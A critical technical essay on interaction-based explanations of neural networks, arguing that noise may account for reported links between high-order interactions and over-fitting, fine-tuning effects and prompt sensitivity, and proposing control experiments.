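If two pairs have average effects of 0.4 and 0.2 in training and 0.3 and 0.1 in testing, the similarity is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. In four image networks, this similarity fell as the order rose. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found the same in three image networks and a small BERT model.

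Noise alone could produce such a decline. Suppose every set of patches, large or small, has a true average effect of 0.1 in both training and test images, so that all the patterns carry over perfectly. If noise leaves a typical error of 0.01 in the averages for pairs, it leaves 0.08 in those for sets of eight. The expected similarity is then about 0.89 for pairs and 0.41 for sets of eight. (It wouldn't fall to zero even for pure noise, which gives about 0.17.)

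Zhang and colleagues compare large interactions only between training and test images. A simple control would be to split the training images in two and compare the halves. If large interactions differ as much between the halves as between training and test images, their low similarity is not evidence about generalisation.

This objection applies less to their other experiment. They gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images and compared 100 of these with 100 normal ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled images. Noise grows with order in the same way for both groups, so the formula alone can't explain the difference. A network can learn a wrong label only by treating that image as an exception. In the extreme case, the score for the wrong label is 3 on the complete picture and 0 whenever any of the ten patches is masked. The formula then gives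 an effect of 3 to the set of all ten patches and 0 to every other set.

The 2025 paper on confusing samples supports the same conclusion. When training continues into over-fitting, complex interactions that largely cancel each other appear on some training images but not on others. The random weights in the network's early layers mainly determine which images are affected. Two networks with different early weights have completely different sets of affected images, even if they share an architecture and training data, so the complexity is not simply a property of difficult images.

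These comparisons are fair evidence that high-order interactions accompany memorisation. They are weaker evidence that the network has learned a pattern involving those particular patches, because any score that changes irregularly as patches are masked also produces large high-order effects.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* proposes that the two kinds of interaction are distributed differently across orders. Generalisable interactions become rarer as the order rises, while non-generalisable ones form a spindle, concentrated at medium orders. Cheng and three co-authors tested this by injecting non-generalisable features into trained networks, and found that the new interactions formed a spindle. They justify the procedure by noting that over-fitted interactions act like random noise on most training samples. But random noise forms a spindle anyway,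 because most sets are of medium size, so this result adds little support for the proposal.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on examples of the desired answers. It sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the interactions. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on data sets about emotions, law and general instructions. They then sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. For each group, they measured the share of the total effect that also appears, with the same sign, in a second model of a different architecture, and the share that remains after positive and negative effects cancel.

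Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. Removed interactions mostly involved many words, and both measures were close to zero for them. Preserved interactions involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their effect also appeared in the second model. After the early stage, the models gained many large new interactions that were specific to one model and largely cancelled each other out, while the gap between training and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that developers should stop it early.

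Their definitions make this result more likely. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is present at every check. If it drops out once and returns, it counts as newly emerged. An interaction with a one-in-ten chance of falling below the threshold at each of ten checks would have only a 35% chance of being preserved. Large sets have noisier effects, so they would tend to be counted as removed or new even if the model had learned nothing. A useful control would change the model's weights at random by a similar amount and count how many interactions appear and disappear.

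Zhang and colleagues also predicted the next word from one group of interactions at a time, and the preserved group did better than the removed one. This is hardly a separate finding, because a group whose effects cancel completely has log-odds of zero, which is a probability of 0.5 whatever patterns the group contains, and any group with a positive total must give the right word a higher probability.

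The models were also all chat or instruction versions, which their developers had already fine-tuned. They may have had little left to learn from more fine-tuning of the same kind, so the conclusion may not apply to models that haven't been fine-tuned.

### Changing the wording of a prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, by Qin and colleagues at Tongji University, used interactions to study why language models react to trivial changes in a prompt. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats, which differed in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS". The words of the question and the options were the input variables. For every interaction that was salient in at least one of two formats, they computed the relative change

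|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|) / 2]

where a and b are its effects in the two formats. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it reverses sign or disappears. Averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best of these is a large change, equivalent to every effect growing or shrinking about four and a half times.

When a model's answer changed with the format, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and only 3% to 7% stayed similar in size and sign. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models. But if the interactions in the two formats were unrelated, about half would have opposite signs by chance. The instability could also come from the method, since two searches on the same model and sentence can find mostly different interactions.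 Extracting the interactions twice from an unchanged prompt would show how much of the measured change occurs even when the wording stays the same.

The measure does capture something about the models, since those with lower sensitivity also gave more consistent answers, and the models' ranking barely changed when Qin and colleagues varied the threshold for salience. Sensitivity was lower in models with supervised fine-tuning, in larger models, in models that use all their parameters for every word, and when the prompt included worked examples.

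All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, even though these were already the most stable and interactions among many words were the least stable. Noise would produce the same result, which Qin and colleagues call unexpected. The relative change is the change in the measured effects divided by their size. When noise is much larger than the true effect, halving the noise halves both, so the relative change stays the same. An improvement can show up only where the true effect is large enough to stand out from the noise, which is mostly in interactions among few words.

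### Separating arithmetic from learning

Zhou and colleagues also use order to explain why small malicious changes to an input can mislead a network. They report that when random noise is added to an input, the variance of its interactions grows exponentially with order, in eight combinations of network and data set. The formula predicts exponential growth if the scores' errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, because masked copies of a picture share many patches, and an error common to all the copies cancels out. The *rate* of growth is therefore the informative number. If the variance doubles with each added variable, the formula's arithmetic is enough to explain it, but a clearly different rate would reveal something about the network.

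For generalisation, the scores that researchers already have would allow a cleaner test. The Walsh–Hadamard transform is another exact way of rewriting 2^n scores as 2^n numbers, one for each set of variables. It gives a score a plus sign if an even number of the set's variables are masked and a minus sign if the number is odd, then averages over *all* the scores. With two variables, the pair's coefficient is

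[v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)] / 4

and the first variable's coefficient is

[v(both) + v(first) − v(second) − v(neither)] / 4

Each coefficient uses all four scores, so independent noise affects them equally. Researchers could then compare large and small sets whose coefficients are about the same size. If the large sets still carried over less well to test data, noise that grows with set size could not be the reason.

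One could also plant a pattern that needs eight patches and holds in both training and test images. If a network learned the pattern and classified the test images correctly, but the matching interaction still had low similarity, the measure would be at fault.

The experiments with mislabelled and confusing images come closest to distinguishing the two explanations, because they compare images using the same formula. They support a link between high orders and over-fitting, but they don't show how much of the decline in similarity comes from noise.

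Even complete success here would support only part of the theory. It would be weak evidence that any particular interaction is faithful, because the results concern how strength is distributed over orders, and many different lists of interactions can have the same distribution. For example, if a network's high-order effects grow as it memorises images, this shows that its scores have become more irregular under masking, but not that the nose, tongue and cheek in one photograph form a pattern that the network uses.

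### What the theory has not yet done

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used interactions to explain some classical phenomena, such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning a new task. A study of forgetting would have to track interactions on inputs from the old task throughout training on the new task.

They also say that how to use the theory to improve a network is an open problem. The most direct approach would be to penalise high-order interactions during training, but they expect this to make the gradients oscillate badly. Ren and colleagues suggest using interactions to find over-fitted training examples, remove them, or stop training early on a few hard ones. Developers can already stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, which takes one run of the network per example instead of the 1,024 needed to compute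 interactions among ten variables. The extra computation would be justified only if interactions helped developers choose a better stopping point or identify harmful examples that ordinary losses miss. Removing those examples would also have to improve accuracy on new data more than removing the same number chosen by their loss.
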